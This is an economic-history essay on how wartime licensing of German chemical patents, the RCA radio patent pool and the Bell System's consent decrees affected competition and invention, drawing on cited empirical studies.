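Haynes estimates that American firms needed nearly a decade to replicate Haber-Bosch, but secrecy explains only part of this delay. Travis points out that they had less reason to hurry than Europeans did. Coke ovens already supplied ammonia, Chile supplied nitrate, and a plant at Niagara Falls made another nitrogen fertiliser.

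### The effect on American invention

Moser and Voena tested whether the licences helped Americans make their own inventions. They collected 128,953 American patents granted between 1875 and 1939 in 19 classes of chemistry, which the patent office divides into 7,248 subclasses. In 336 subclasses, at least one American firm had taken a licence to a seized patent. They compared how patenting by Americans changed after 1918 in these subclasses and in the others. Better scientific training and new tariffs helped American chemists in both groups, so their effects should largely cancel out.

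Patenting by Americans rose by about 20 per cent more in the licensed subclasses than in the others. In one of the main estimates, each licensed subclass gained an extra 0.151 American patents a year; the postwar average across all subclasses was 0.619 a year.

The gain first became statistically clear in patents granted in 1927 and was largest from the early 1930s. The patent office took two or three years to grant a patent, so the largest rise in applications began around 1928 or 1929, six to nine years after most of the licences. This delay is roughly what one would expect if firms had to learn to make the German products before they could improve on them.

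American firms chose which patents to license, which could have distorted the comparison if they picked fields that were about to grow anyway. But they tended to pick fields where Americans had been weak. Americans had produced half of the earlier inventions in the licensed subclasses, compared with 85 per cent in all subclasses with available seized patents. Moser and Voena therefore think their method understates the effect. They also checked French inventors, who could not obtain the licences, and found no similar rise.

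The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The patent office lists many inventions under several subclasses, and when Moser and Voena counted each patent only under its main one, the gain shrank to 8 per cent and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The effect was still clear when they used the number of licences in a subclass as an alternative measure.

Results for Du Pont also suggest that much of the learning took place inside the firm. An additional licence to Du Pont was associated with about four times as many additional Du Pont patents as an additional licence to another company. This may be partly because Du Pont chose licences in fields where it already planned to work.

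### How German inventors responded

Critics often object that compulsory licences discourage the inventors who lose control of their patents. In *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?* (2015), Baten, Bianchi and Moser looked for this effect in 79,591 chemical patents applied for in Germany between 1900 and 1930. They divided chemistry into 212 fields, 101 of which included a patent that the Americans had licensed. BASF and Bayer had owned well over half of the licensed patents.

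German inventors patented more in the affected fields after 1918. Applications there rose from 10.77 to 16.49 a year per field, while those in other fields rose only from 5.05 to 5.54. After allowing for other influences, Baten and colleagues put the gain at 28 per cent. Some of it may have come from minor patents filed for strategic reasons, but the rise was still 17 per cent among patents that their owners thought worth renewing for at least five years.

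The increase was largest in fields that had seen little competition before, so the three economists suggested that the threat of new rivals pushed German firms to invent more. Another possible reason is that the licences applied only to American patents, so German firms kept their patents at home, their experienced staff and their unpublished methods. German inventors also quickly returned to patenting in America. In the chemical classes that Moser and Voena studied, they received 259 American patents in 1911, 32 in 1919 and 353 in 1930.

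Regular compulsory licensing could still be harmful. The seizure was a wartime measure, and German firms had little reason to expect the United States to do the same to their next inventions. Moser and Voena make a similar point about one-off emergencies.

Both studies also measure invention by counting patents, which works better in chemistry than in most industries. Baten and colleagues cite company surveys by Levin and others (1987) and by Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000) as evidence that patents protect chemicals and drugs exceptionally well. Even so, BASF kept part of its most valuable process secret. In other industries, patent counts may miss much more, including methods for training AI models. Moser's earlier research on inventions shown at world's fairs found that most had no patent.

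## RCA: a patent pool over American radio

In 1919, when General Electric (GE) bought American Marconi, no company in the United States could lawfully make a complete modern radio. Edwin Loftin, a naval officer whom Howeth quotes, found that year that none of the Navy's suppliers owned enough basic patents to make a whole transmitter or receiver. One reason was the deadlock over the three-element tube. Another was a dispute over the feedback circuit, which strengthens a faint signal by returning part of a tube's output to its input. GE, the US government, the inventor Edwin Armstrong and American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T), which owned the Bell telephone companies, had rival claims to the circuit, and the courts did not settle them until 1934.

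By mid-1921 a group of large companies had solved the problem for themselves by sharing their patents. They sold their radios through the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), which later collected royalties from most other American set makers until 1957.

### How the pool formed

RCA grew out of a dispute over GE's Alexanderson alternator. After the war the British Marconi company offered about $3 million for 24 of these transmitters, then another $1 million towards their development. The Navy opposed the sale, and GE bought American Marconi instead. RCA took over that company's property, patents and licences in November 1919, according to Time's *A Radio Monopoly?*.

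GE and RCA now had Marconi's patent on the two-element tube, but AT&T had bought De Forest's patent on the three-element tube. On 3 January 1920 Rear Admiral A. J. Hepburn, acting head of the Navy's engineering bureau, wrote to GE and AT&T urging them to settle. He explained that merchant ships were switching to continuous-wave transmitters, whose signals only tubes could receive satisfactorily. Because the patent dispute kept tubes off the market, these ships could not communicate well with one another, which put lives at risk in an emergency.

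The Navy also wanted cheaper tubes. Eleven days later it told manufacturers that a tube transmitter cost $1,000 a year to maintain, ten times as much as an arc transmitter (an older continuous-wave type) of the same power.

GE and AT&T exchanged licences on 1 July 1920. The 1932 consent decree in *United States v. Radio Corporation of America et al* (U.S. District Court, D. Delaware) lists the agreements that followed. RCA made one in March 1921 with United Fruit, which used radio to run its banana ships. Westinghouse, GE's main rival in electrical goods, joined that June and brought the Armstrong feedback patent it had bought. The partners received RCA shares in return for their patents, according to EBSCO's *Antitrust Prosecution Forces RCA to Restructure*. Howeth writes that RCA owned or could use more than 2,000 patents in 1921.

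The agreements also divided the business. GE and Westinghouse made radio sets and tubes, and RCA sold them. AT&T kept telephone service, including radio links that carried calls for paying customers. The magazine Radio Broadcast reported that RCA's licences from its partners were exclusive in certain fields, so an outsider whom RCA turned away could not get the same rights in those fields from GE or AT&T. Public broadcasting barely existed when the companies first signed, and they later quarrelled over who had the right to it. GE and AT&T revised their agreement in July 1926.

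### RCA's control of tubes

The settlement partly did what the Navy had asked, since GE could now make three-element tubes without fear of a suit. But only RCA sold these tubes, and it refused to supply its competitors in ship radio. Shipowners therefore had to lease or buy RCA equipment. The Navy could no longer get competing bids for modern sets, because no other manufacturer had enough patents.

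In April 1921 the Navy wrote to GE and AT&T again, warning that their agreement might "take on the appearance of furthering a monopoly rather than breaking it". RCA did not let competing ship stations use its tubes until about August 1922, and Howeth writes that no competitor could have survived for long under RCA's conditions.

RCA had less control over the market for home radios, which grew quickly after broadcasting took off. Its receiver sales rose from $1.5 million in 1921 to $22.5 million in 1923, but the 1923 figure was only about 19 per cent of the market. About 200 other companies sold the rest, often as partly assembled sets without tubes. Customers bought the tubes for these sets separately, and RCA sold its tubes for amateur use only. Seventeen of the companies had licences from Armstrong, granted before he sold the feedback patent to Westinghouse.

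In May 1923 RCA sued one of the seventeen, A. H. Grebe, arguing that anyone who made a set for use with its tubes infringed its tube patents. If the courts had agreed, Armstrong's licences would have been nearly worthless, because the receivers needed tubes to work.

The suit caused a public outcry. The House of Representatives had already asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the industry. In a passage of its 1923 report quoted in Radio Broadcast, the commission warned that a win for RCA would "prevent all competition in the sale of complete sets". It also found that RCA had a virtual monopoly in international radio communication, controlling every high-power American station that the government did not own.

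An article in Radio Broadcast made a reasonable defense of RCA, pointing out that its shareholders had not yet received any profits and that many of the complaining manufacturers were infringers. RCA's small share of set sales also shows that its patents had not kept competitors out of the home market by then. However, suing hundreds of small companies takes time, and when a market doubles in a year, sales can grow faster than a company can enforce its patents.

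The commission later issued a formal complaint against RCA and seven other companies. Time's *Radio Monopoly?* reports that it accused them of forming a monopoly to keep control of the industry after their existing patents ran out. The commission dismissed the complaint in 1928.

### Package licences

RCA at first planned to sell every radio in the country itself, with GE and Westinghouse making them. According to Peter Scott's *Patents, Antitrust, and the Evolution of the Early British and American Radio Equipment Industries*, antitrust pressure soon forced it to license other manufacturers. By the late 1920s it was offering them a package licence that covered its own and its partners' patents for a single royalty.

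Licensed manufacturers paid RCA a royalty of 7½ per cent of the price they charged wholesalers. Until July 1929 that price included the wooden cabinet, which used none of RCA's inventions, as Radio Retailer & Jobber (1929) reported. A licensee also had to guarantee RCA at least $100,000 a year, according to Radio Broadcast.

Suppose a company bills a wholesaler $80 for a radio, $30 of which is for the cabinet. Under the original terms it owes RCA 7½ per cent of $80, or $6. With the cabinet excluded, it owes 7½ per cent of $50, or $3.75, leaving aside a 15-cent charge on cabinets and packing cases. The guaranteed minimum of $100,000 a year matters more to a small company. At $6 a set, a manufacturer has to sell almost 16,700 radios a year to reach that minimum. One that sells only 5,000 still owes the full amount, or $20 a set, a quarter of the price. These terms favoured established companies,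 and Time counted only 34 licensed set makers.

The early licences also required set makers to buy from RCA the tubes that came with each new radio. Other tube makers sued, including the De Forest company, which was by then in receivership. In 1928 a federal court in Delaware barred RCA from enforcing the requirement.

Under a package licence, a manufacturer paid the same royalty whether its radios used one of RCA's patents or all of them. It therefore saved nothing by designing around a patent or waiting for one to expire. RCA could go on collecting royalties long after its original patents had expired, provided it kept adding new ones.

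Licensing terms were worse in Britain, where Marconi held a similar position, faced no antitrust pressure and charged a fixed sum for each tube in a set. British manufacturers reduced their royalties by using fewer tubes that each did several jobs, which made their radios more expensive to build. Scott argues that this kept cheap "midget" radios off the British market, while such radios sustained the American industry in the early 1930s. RCA charged a percentage royalty, which didn't give manufacturers the same reason to use fewer tubes.

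### The neutrodyne

The best workaround for independent manufacturers was a circuit that Louis Hazeltine, an American professor, invented in 1922. In the tubes of the time, some of the amplified signal leaked back to the input, so a set with several stages of amplification tended to squeal. Hazeltine's circuit, the neutrodyne, cancelled the leak with a small signal of the opposite sign. It made a radio sensitive and quiet without using feedback, which Armstrong's patent covered.

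About a dozen manufacturers made neutrodyne sets. They worked through Independent Radio Manufacturers, which held the exclusive licence to Hazeltine's patents and so ran a small pool of its own. The group also used its patents against other independents. *Hazeltine Corporation v. AH Grebe & Co* (U.S. District Court, E.D. New York, 1927) concerned two suits against Grebe, which RCA had sued four years earlier.

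Radio Broadcast observed that Hazeltine's opponents attacked the neutrodyne on contradictory grounds. Armstrong's licensees sued on the theory that it used feedback, while RCA sued on the theory that it did not and therefore infringed two other patents on cancelling the leak, one from GE and one from AT&T.

In November 1927 Hazeltine's company sued RCA, and the trial judge held that RCA had infringed his patent on the circuit. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the finding for two RCA models, the Radiola 16 and 17, in *Hazeltine Corp. v. Radio Corp* (1932).

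Despite these victories, the manufacturers still depended on RCA. A neutrodyne set needed tubes, and it amplified the signal in a series of tuned stages, an arrangement covered by another Alexanderson patent, owned by GE. After courts ruled on both men's patents, established manufacturers hurried to take RCA licences. Some then discovered that they also needed a licence from Hazeltine and had to pay two royalties, much like the buyers of brass in Cournot's example.

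Hazeltine's company became a licensor much like RCA. According to the argument before the Supreme Court in *Automatic Radio v Hazeltine* (1950), some 130 manufacturers held its licences. The licences allowed them to make radios for homes and schools but not for restaurants or railway stations.

### What the 1932 decree left in place

In the spring of 1930 the Justice Department sued RCA and its partners, alleging that the pool illegally restrained trade. The defendants settled shortly before trial but insisted, Time reported, that they had broken no law.

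The decree of 21 November 1932 required GE and Westinghouse to give up half of their RCA shares within three months and nearly all the rest within three years. Their people also had to leave RCA's board. The defendants could no longer treat their licences to one another as exclusive or enforce the clauses that kept each of them out of the others' business. The court dismissed AT&T from the case on the same day.

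But the decree did not require anyone to license an outsider, and it limited neither royalties nor package licensing. GE, for example, could now license its own radio patents to a newcomer but did not have to. RCA could still license its former partners' patents along with its own, and no set maker could easily do without the combined package.

The division of markets also partly survived. According to the trade magazine Broadcasting, when the government settled with AT&T in 1956, the Justice Department charged that a later agreement had again divided electronics, giving telephones and communications to AT&T, radio and television to RCA, and electric power to GE and Westinghouse.

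### Zenith and the 1958 decree

In 1954 the government sued RCA again, this time over package licensing. It alleged that RCA had gathered rights to about 10,000 patents and licensed them only as a block, which left other companies little reason to do their own research. It did not accuse RCA of monopolising the manufacture of radios or televisions.

A private lawsuit produced results before the government's case did. Zenith, a Chicago manufacturer, had fought RCA in court for eleven years and was seeking $61.7 million. According to Time, RCA settled for $10 million in 1957, by which time the average royalty on radios was only about 2 per cent. RCA promptly offered most of its other licensees new agreements with no royalty on black-and-white television. Its patent income had been more than $20 million a year, and Television Digest (1958) reported that it dropped to almost nothing. The pending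 government case may also have encouraged RCA to give way.

The consent decree of 28 October 1958 made the change permanent and went much further than the 1932 decree. RCA had to license about 12,000 existing patents royalty-free to anyone who asked, for equipment that sends or receives signals, such as radio, television and radar. Applicants could choose which patents they wanted and could challenge them in court. For patents granted over the next ten years, RCA could charge a reasonable royalty, which a judge would set if the parties could not agree within 90 days. During those ten years, RCA could not buy patents from outside inventors without the court's permission.

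The decree also required RCA to give its licensees, for ten years and at roughly cost, the technical information they needed to use its inventions. The American licences to German chemical patents had left out such know-how.

A hundred patents on colour television went into a new pool. Any manufacturer could use them free if it contributed its own colour patents, and a manufacturer with none could join anyway. The government was thus using a patent pool to remedy the harm from an earlier one, but this pool had open membership and charged no royalties. Hazeltine's company stayed out because, its vice president said, joining would be foolish for a business that earned its income from royalties and made no sets.

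In a parallel criminal case RCA pleaded no contest and paid $100,000, about half of one per cent of its former annual royalties. Several manufacturers told Television Digest that the decree made little immediate difference because they had stopped paying royalties a year earlier. The newsletter raised the possibility that they would eventually pay more. RCA had regularly bought important patents and included them in its package, whereas each owner of a new patent would now seek licensees.

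### Do patent pools help or hinder invention?

The main argument for pools is that they replace lawsuits and stacked royalties with a single licence. The Supreme Court accepted this reasoning in 1931, when it upheld a pool of patents on making gasoline. Sher, Lutinski and Tennis, three American lawyers, agree that pools can clear blocking patents but warn that pools can also shield weak patents from challenge and deter companies from developing rival technologies. RCA's pool had both kinds of effect, since it made the three-element tube available and then controlled who could buy it.

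The first American patent pool joined the leading makers of sewing machines from 1856 to 1877. In *Do Patent Pools Encourage Innovation?* (2009), the economists Ryan Lampe and Petra Moser found that patenting slowed once the pool existed, especially among its members, and recovered only after it ended. Gains in the number of stitches a machine could sew per minute also slowed and then recovered, so the slowdown was not just a change in how often companies filed for patents. The pool did reduce the cost of licensing the nine patents that a modern machine required. But outsiders paid more than members, and new companies turned to inferior designs that avoided the pool's patents.

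A single industry could be a special case, so Lampe and Moser (2013), in *Patent Pools, Competition, and Innovation*, examined 20 pools in 20 different industries. All formed between 1931 and 1938, when the government tolerated cooperation between competitors in the hope of ending the Depression. Their products ranged from Phillips screws to furniture covers. The data cover 75,396 patent applications from 1921 to 1948. Lampe and Moser compared 433 narrow fields of technology in which a pool held at least one patent with 828 closely related fields in which it held none.

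Before the pools formed, patent applications followed similar trends in the pooled fields and the related fields. Afterwards, applications fell from 2.54 to 2.40 a year in the pooled fields and rose from 2.70 to 2.94 in the related fields, widening the gap by 0.38 a year. After allowing for other differences, Lampe and Moser estimate that each additional pooled patent in a field reduced applications there by 14 per cent. The estimated drop was 11 per cent after weighting patents by later citations, and about 9 per cent using a statistical model for count data. Outsiders had filed about 97 per cent of the applications, so they accounted for most of the decline.

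Nearly all of the effect came from fields in which a pool had combined the patents of competing companies. The effect was much smaller where all the pooled patents came from one company, although inventors in those fields had the same relief from lawsuits and stacked royalties. Lampe and Moser conclude that weaker competition caused the harm. An outsider who improved on a pooled product risked facing all the members in court together, and members that had divided the market had less reason to outdo each other.

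The sample probably overstates the harm a typical pool does. Most of the patent lists came from antitrust case records, so pools the government never prosecuted are likely to be missing. Research on recent pools is mixed. Lampe and Moser cite one study that found innovation increased in compact discs and others that found it declined in optical disc drives.

RCA's pool was formed too early to be in the sample, but it combined both kinds of patents. The two tube patents were useless without each other, and sharing them ended a deadlock. But GE and AT&T also contributed competing patents, such as those on their two methods of stopping amplifiers from squealing. Licensing only the patents that blocked each other would have got tubes to the Navy's ships and left the companies competing in everything else.

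Colour film suggests what such rivalry can achieve. In the early 1930s Eastman Kodak and Technicolor were each developing a cheaper way to shoot in colour, using a single strip of film. They pooled their patents in 1934, and the work slowed. Consent decrees dissolved the pool in 1948 and 1950, and Kodak soon introduced its single-strip Eastmancolor film. The share of films made in colour rose from 20 per cent in 1950 to 58 per cent in 1954, although competition from television gave the studios another reason to switch.

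## The Bell System: telephone patents, refused connections and the 1956 decree

AT&T was a partner in RCA's radio pool, but its main business was an older monopoly in telephones. It controlled most of the country's local telephone companies, the long-distance lines between them, and Western Electric, which made their equipment. In 1925 it added a research company, Bell Laboratories. Together these companies were known as the Bell System. Bell's basic patents expired in the 1890s, but the system still ran more than 85 per cent of local telephone service in the 1970s.

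### The telephone patents

Alexander Graham Bell received his two basic telephone patents in 1876 and 1877. In 1879 the Boston investors who owned them made a deal with their strongest rival, the telegraph company Western Union. According to *Telephomania* (2014), an essay on the first telephone exchanges, Western Union kept telegraphy and left telephones to the investors. Other challengers fought the patents in court until 1888, when the Supreme Court upheld them four to three. According to the online magazine Mises Wire, the first patent expired in March 1893 and the second in January 1894.

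Until then Bell charged high prices and served few people. Richard Gabel writes in *The Early Competitive Era in Telephone Communication, 1893-1920* that it concentrated on customers within a mile of an exchange, usually in a business district, and largely neglected suburbs and farms. Dissatisfied customers had no other telephone company to switch to. In November 1886 Bell announced that subscribers in Rochester, New York, would pay for each call instead of a flat fee, and nearly all of them gave up their telephones. Nix and Gabel (1993) write in *AT&T's Strategic Response to Competition* that the city had almost no telephone service for 18 months, until the company backed down.

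Independent companies entered the market as soon as the patents expired, first in small Midwestern towns. They offered the flat rates that customers preferred. The number of telephones in the country grew by about 6 per cent a year in the last decade of the patents, by 19 per cent in 1895 and by almost 48 per cent in 1899. By 1907 the independents had 3.0 million telephones and Bell had 3.1 million.

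Prices also fell. Bell's average revenue per telephone dropped from $88 in 1895 to $43 in 1907, and Purple Motes' *early U.S. telephone competition* finds a similar fall of about half after adjusting for inflation. Theodore Vail, who returned as AT&T's president in 1907, credited lower costs rather than competition. He pointed out that rates had fallen just as much where Bell had no rival. Between 1894 and 1909, Bell's business rate dropped by 48 per cent in exchanges with competition and 47 per cent in exchanges without it. But Gabel found no comparable savings from the years when patents protected Bell, and after 1894 a rival could open in any town where Bell kept its prices high.

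Bell had expected protection from a newer patent, which it obtained in 1891 and which would not expire until 1908. The patent covered an improved transmitter, the part of a telephone that turns speech into an electric current. The federal government challenged it over delays at the patent office and lost. But when Bell sued an independent manufacturer in 1895, the court interpreted the patent so narrowly that it no longer kept anyone out. Bell continued to file infringement suits until 1907, when Vail persuaded the directors that they could not control competition by suing.

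### Refusing to connect rival networks

Bell's managers relied on their long-distance network as well as on patents. When the basic patents expired, Bell owned every long-distance line in the country, according to *The Competitive Years*, a history of the period. E. J. Hall, a senior manager, had argued in 1888 that the success of local exchanges would depend largely on how well they connected with these lines. Bell therefore refused to connect most independents, including many in places where it offered no service of its own.

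Bell's refusal to connect hurt the smaller network more. Suppose a town has 1,000 Bell subscribers and 500 with an independent company. If the two exchanges connect, every subscriber can call the other 1,499 and choose the cheaper or better service. If Bell refuses, its subscribers lose access to 500 people, while the independent's lose access to 1,000. A shop that wants to hear from every customer then has to rent two telephones. In 1902, two or more companies competed in 451 of the 1,002 larger towns and cities that had telephones.

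Even so, the independents won half the market while Bell was refusing to connect them. Judging from Gabel's figures, this was probably because most independents expanded into areas next to Bell's rather than duplicating its lines, and because a farmer who mainly wanted to call neighbours and the nearest town lost little by being cut off from Chicago. Companies could also provide a second telephone fairly cheaply, since the instrument and its wiring cost about $20 of the roughly $200 invested per subscriber.

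The independents found Bell's long-distance service harder to match, partly because of patents that Bell bought from outside inventors. Michael Pupin of Columbia University invented the loading coil, which reduced the fading of voices along a wire and made much longer lines practical. AT&T bought the rights to the coil and later to De Forest's three-element tube, which could amplify a fading signal. Gabel writes that before 1907 Bell did little basic research and concentrated on buying patents that would extend its control.

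Vail built up a research staff and added its patents to the purchased ones. In a 1927 memorandum, the AT&T executive J. E. Otterson argued that the company should protect its telephone business by continuing research in fields that bordered on its own, so as "to always have something to trade" with companies that might otherwise enter telephony. A federal investigation in 1934 found that Bell owned or controlled 9,255 patents and used only 4,225 of them.

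Vail also began buying up competitors instead of trying to outbuild them. He promoted this policy under the slogan "universal service", by which he meant a single system run by AT&T. In December 1913 the company settled an antitrust dispute by agreeing, in the Kingsbury Commitment, to let rival carriers connect to its network. Cybertelecom's *AT&T's Kingsbury Commitment and the end of telephone competition* (2017) treats this agreement as ending competition rather than saving it.

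That judgment is reasonable, although connection was not the only cause. An independent that could use AT&T's long-distance lines had less reason to help build a rival network, and by then Bell had been absorbing its competitors for six years. The trade publication Broadband Breakfast reports that AT&T's share of telephones recovered from about half in 1910 to between 80 and 90 per cent in the 1920s, partly because of lawsuits and political lobbying. Local competition lasted until about 1921, according to Sterling, Bernt and Weiss's *Era of Competition (1893–1921)*. That year Congress passed the Willis-Graham Act, which allowed competing telephone companies to merge with regulators' approval.

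### The closed market for equipment

By the middle of the century, Bell's operating companies owned or controlled 85 per cent of local telephone facilities and 98 per cent of long-distance ones. They bought all their equipment from Western Electric, which therefore had more than 90 per cent of the American market for telephone equipment. An outside manufacturer could sell to the independent companies, but not to Bell. It could not sell to Bell's subscribers either, because the operating companies would not connect its telephones.

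Regulation may have strengthened Bell's reasons for keeping this market closed. State commissions limited what the operating companies could charge for local service, but it was harder to judge whether Western Electric's prices were fair, so Bell could hope to earn more on equipment than on calls. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, call this incentive debatable because the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulated long-distance service, was supposed to prevent such abuses.

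Another reason was that new products could hurt existing ones. Bell Laboratories developed an answering machine in 1934, but company documents show that managers kept it from the public because they feared it would reduce demand for calls. Schnitzer and Watzinger (2023), in *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech, We Should Look Back to AT&T*, cite it as an example of an invention that customers missed under the monopoly.

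### The 1949 suit and the 1956 decree

The US government sued AT&T and Western Electric on 14 January 1949. It wanted to separate Western Electric from AT&T, split Western Electric into three competing companies, and require Bell to buy equipment through competitive bidding and license its patents at reasonable royalties. The complaint alleged that Bell had refused patent licences to competitors and threatened telephone companies with infringement suits to make them take licences on its terms.

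In 1952 the Department of Defense helped Bell win a pause in the case because of the Korean War. Bell Laboratories had worked on radar and about a thousand other military projects during the Second World War, and Bell also ran Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory. After Dwight Eisenhower became president, his attorney general, Herbert Brownell, invited AT&T to suggest concessions that would cause it "no real injury", and AT&T offered to license its patents. Investors seem to have liked how the talks were going, since by early 1954 AT&T's shares had gained about 11 per cent relative to those of other large companies.

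The case ended with a consent decree on 24 January 1956. Bell had to license all its existing patents free of charge to anyone who applied, except General Electric, Westinghouse and RCA, which already had cross-licences with it. The decree covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3 per cent of all unexpired American patents. For later patents, Bell could charge reasonable royalties. It also had to stay out of every business except telecommunications. But Bell kept Western Electric, and Bell's operating companies could go on buying everything from that company.

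Bell had tried to limit what it gave away. Any patent issued after the cut-off date could still earn royalties, and from early 1955, when Bell must have known the outline of the settlement, its pending applications began to take unusually long to become patents.

A House subcommittee investigated the settlement and in 1959 called it "devoid of merit". Stanley Barnes, who headed the Justice Department's antitrust division during the negotiations, had said in 1954 that compulsory licensing at reasonable rates was "only good window dressing" because Western Electric was already too far ahead for rivals to catch up. He later defended the decree, arguing that it confined Bell to a regulated industry.

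### What the free patents did for invention

Watzinger and colleagues measured the decree's effects by counting how often other companies' patents cited Bell's. A company could now use a Bell invention without paying, but it still had to cite the patent if it patented an improvement, so citations can be used to count follow-on inventions. The count is rough because patent examiners add some citations themselves.

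The economists used only Bell patents issued before 1949, so the lawsuit could not have influenced what Bell chose to patent. They matched each one with other companies' patents from the same year and technology class that had been cited equally often before the suit. The sample contained 4,533 Bell patents and 70,180 comparison patents. From 1949 to 1954, other companies cited both groups at almost the same rate. In 1955, soon after the first press reports of a settlement, other companies began citing the Bell patents more often. The difference disappeared around 1960, when the average patent in the sample expired.

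Without the decree, a Bell patent would have received an estimated 0.115 citations a year from other companies between 1955 and 1960. The decree added 0.020, a rise of 17 per cent. If the effect was the same for all 7,820 patents, it produced more than 900 additional citations. The economists valued the resulting inventions at up to $5.7 billion, but that upper limit applies only if none of them would have been made without the free licences.

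Young and small inventors accounted for about 70 per cent of the increase. The economists defined this group as companies and individuals who had first patented less than ten years before citing Bell and held fewer than ten patents before 1949. Their citations rose by 32 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for everyone else. Bell had usually wanted patents in exchange for its own, but under the decree a new company did not need to offer any.

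Two checks support the view that the decree caused the increase. Companies that already had access to Bell's patents (General Electric, RCA, Westinghouse and the telephone company ITT) did not cite them more often after the decree. A general surge of interest in Bell's fields would probably have raised their citations too. The increase appeared only among inventors with no connection to Bell, so it did not come from engineers who had left the company and taken their knowledge with them.

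These figures come from the 2017 working paper. The version that Watzinger and colleagues published in 2020 also concludes that the decree led to a lasting increase in invention, but only outside telecommunications. *Antitrust and innovation* (2021), a summary of that version by the journal's publisher, the American Economic Association, dates the start of the increase to 1956 rather than 1955 and puts the upper value at $5.8 billion. A later test on the same patents, excluding those related to the transistor, found an increase of 0.18 citations against an average of 1.09 for the comparison patents, again about 17 per cent.

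Bell itself built on its licensed patents a little less than before, but the increase among other companies outweighed this. Bell's total patenting stayed close to what the economists would have expected without the decree. It had little reason to cut research, because regulators let it earn a return on its investment and it could charge for new patents. But it shifted its research towards telephones, the only business it was still allowed to enter.

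### Why telephone makers gained so little

About 42 per cent of the licensed patents were used mainly in telephones and telegraphs, the industry the government had sued to open. Yet almost all the additional citations came from other industries, such as measuring instruments, audio equipment and motor vehicles. In telecommunications, even young and small companies showed no clear increase. The total number of new patents, whether or not they cited Bell's, did rise in telecommunications, but much less than elsewhere.

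A lack of buyers explains this better than a lack of know-how, because the decree also required Bell to provide technical information. A hypothetical manufacturer could spend $700,000 to develop a better telephone. It would earn $4 on each one before royalties, and a Bell patent would cost it $1 a telephone. Americans buy a million telephones a year, and the company expects to win a fifth of any market it can enter, for one year. In an open market it would sell 200,000 telephones. It would earn $600,000 if it paid the royalty, less than the cost of development, but $800,000 if the patent were free, so it would go ahead. If Bell's companies control 85 per cent of the market and refuse to buy from it, it can sell only 30,000 telephones and would earn just $120,000 even with a free patent.

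In most other industries, Bell owned useful patents but did not make or buy the products, and the decree barred it from starting. New companies in those industries could sell to anyone. A witness before the House subcommittee made the same point, calling the right to manufacture a product with no market "rather a useless thing".

A shortage of good ideas among engineers does not seem to explain why telecommunications lagged. Bell's own patenting in the field did not appear to slow, and companies continued to cite its telecommunications patents at a similar rate to its others.

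### Licensing the transistor

Before the decree, Bell had licensed its most important invention, the transistor. Its researchers built the first working one in 1947. Like De Forest's tube, a transistor can amplify or switch an electric current, but it is smaller, more reliable and uses less power. In 1952 Bell offered to license the patents to all companies on standard terms. A licensee paid $25,000 in advance, which counted towards later royalties. Bell cut the royalty from 5 per cent of a transistor's price in 1950 to 2 per cent in 1953.

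Bell also taught its licensees how to make transistors. In April 1952 more than 100 people from about 40 companies attended a nine-day course, which included a visit to Western Electric's transistor factory. More than 30 companies then took licences. Bell published the course material in books that engineers nicknamed "Ma Bell's cookbook". Jack Kilby, who later co-invented the integrated circuit, attended for Centralab. Sony, then small and struggling, obtained a licence soon afterwards and sold more than 1.5 million pocket radios.

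The pending antitrust suit probably encouraged this generosity, because high prices would have drawn attention to Bell's power. Some engineers, including Jack Morton of Bell Laboratories, also favoured licensing because Bell could learn from what other companies did with the device.

Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2021), in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, used the same matching method to study 72 transistor-related patents. Citations by other companies rose by about 135 per cent relative to the comparison patents. The earlier working paper estimated 52 per cent using a broader definition of transistor patents, so the size of the increase depends heavily on which patents are counted. Because it is hard to find a fair comparison for such an exceptional invention, Nagler and colleagues also compared citations to the same transistor patents from different industries.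 Citations from outside telecommunications rose sharply, while those from within it hardly changed.

Citations did not rise further when the 1956 decree abolished the royalties. Nagler and colleagues conclude that access to the patents and Bell's teaching mattered more than the price. But the royalty had already fallen to 2 per cent by then, so the result does not show that a high royalty would have been harmless.

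The courses seem to have helped. Citations by companies that attended rose to about seven times the normal rate, while citations by all other companies roughly doubled. But companies with strong plans for the transistor were the most likely to attend, which must explain some of the difference. Companies that did not attend still accounted for two-thirds of the total increase, which suggests that many could learn enough from the patents and the published books. American makers of German drugs had found the German patents much less helpful, but they had no published manual to work from.

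Intel co-founder Gordon Moore later credited the 1949 suit with letting the independent semiconductor industry start. The 1956 decree may have had a similar effect in software. Gilbert (2019) notes that some writers credit it with helping the Unix operating system succeed. Bell Laboratories created Unix in 1969, when the decree barred AT&T from the computer business.

### Outside devices on Bell's lines

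AT&T's terms of service barred customers from attaching any device it had not supplied. AT&T applied the rule even to the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over a telephone's mouthpiece to keep people nearby from overhearing the speaker. The FCC sided with AT&T. In November 1956, ten months after the decree, a federal appeals court in Washington overturned the FCC's decision, holding that subscribers could use their telephones in ways that benefited them and did not harm the public.

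The Carterfone case went further. Thomas Carter, a Texas businessman, sold a device that linked two-way radios to the telephone network. An operator placed an ordinary handset in a cradle, and sound passed between the telephone and the radio without any electrical connection. AT&T threatened to cut off customers who used it. In 1968 the FCC ruled that AT&T could not ban outside devices unless they harmed the network.

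AT&T then required customers to rent its protective unit before connecting another company's equipment. The extra cost made rival products less attractive even though they were now legal. During the 1970s the FCC replaced this requirement with technical rules, and any manufacturer that met them could sell telephones, answering machines and modems directly to the public. The Carterfone ruling thus gave outside manufacturers access to customers, which the free patents had not done. But it did little for makers of exchange switches and other network equipment, because their main customers were still Bell's operating companies.

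### The break-up

The government sued again in November 1974. It alleged that Bell's operating companies bought most of their equipment from Western Electric, refused to connect other makers' devices, and blocked competing long-distance companies from their local networks. One such competitor, MCI, carried calls by microwave radio and needed Bell's local lines to reach its customers.

The Defense Department again opposed a break-up, and members of the Reagan administration pressed for a settlement. William Baxter, who ran the case at the Justice Department, refused to drop it. He believed that regulation itself gave a company a reason to monopolise neighbouring markets, so he wanted to separate the regulated local networks from the businesses that could face competition.

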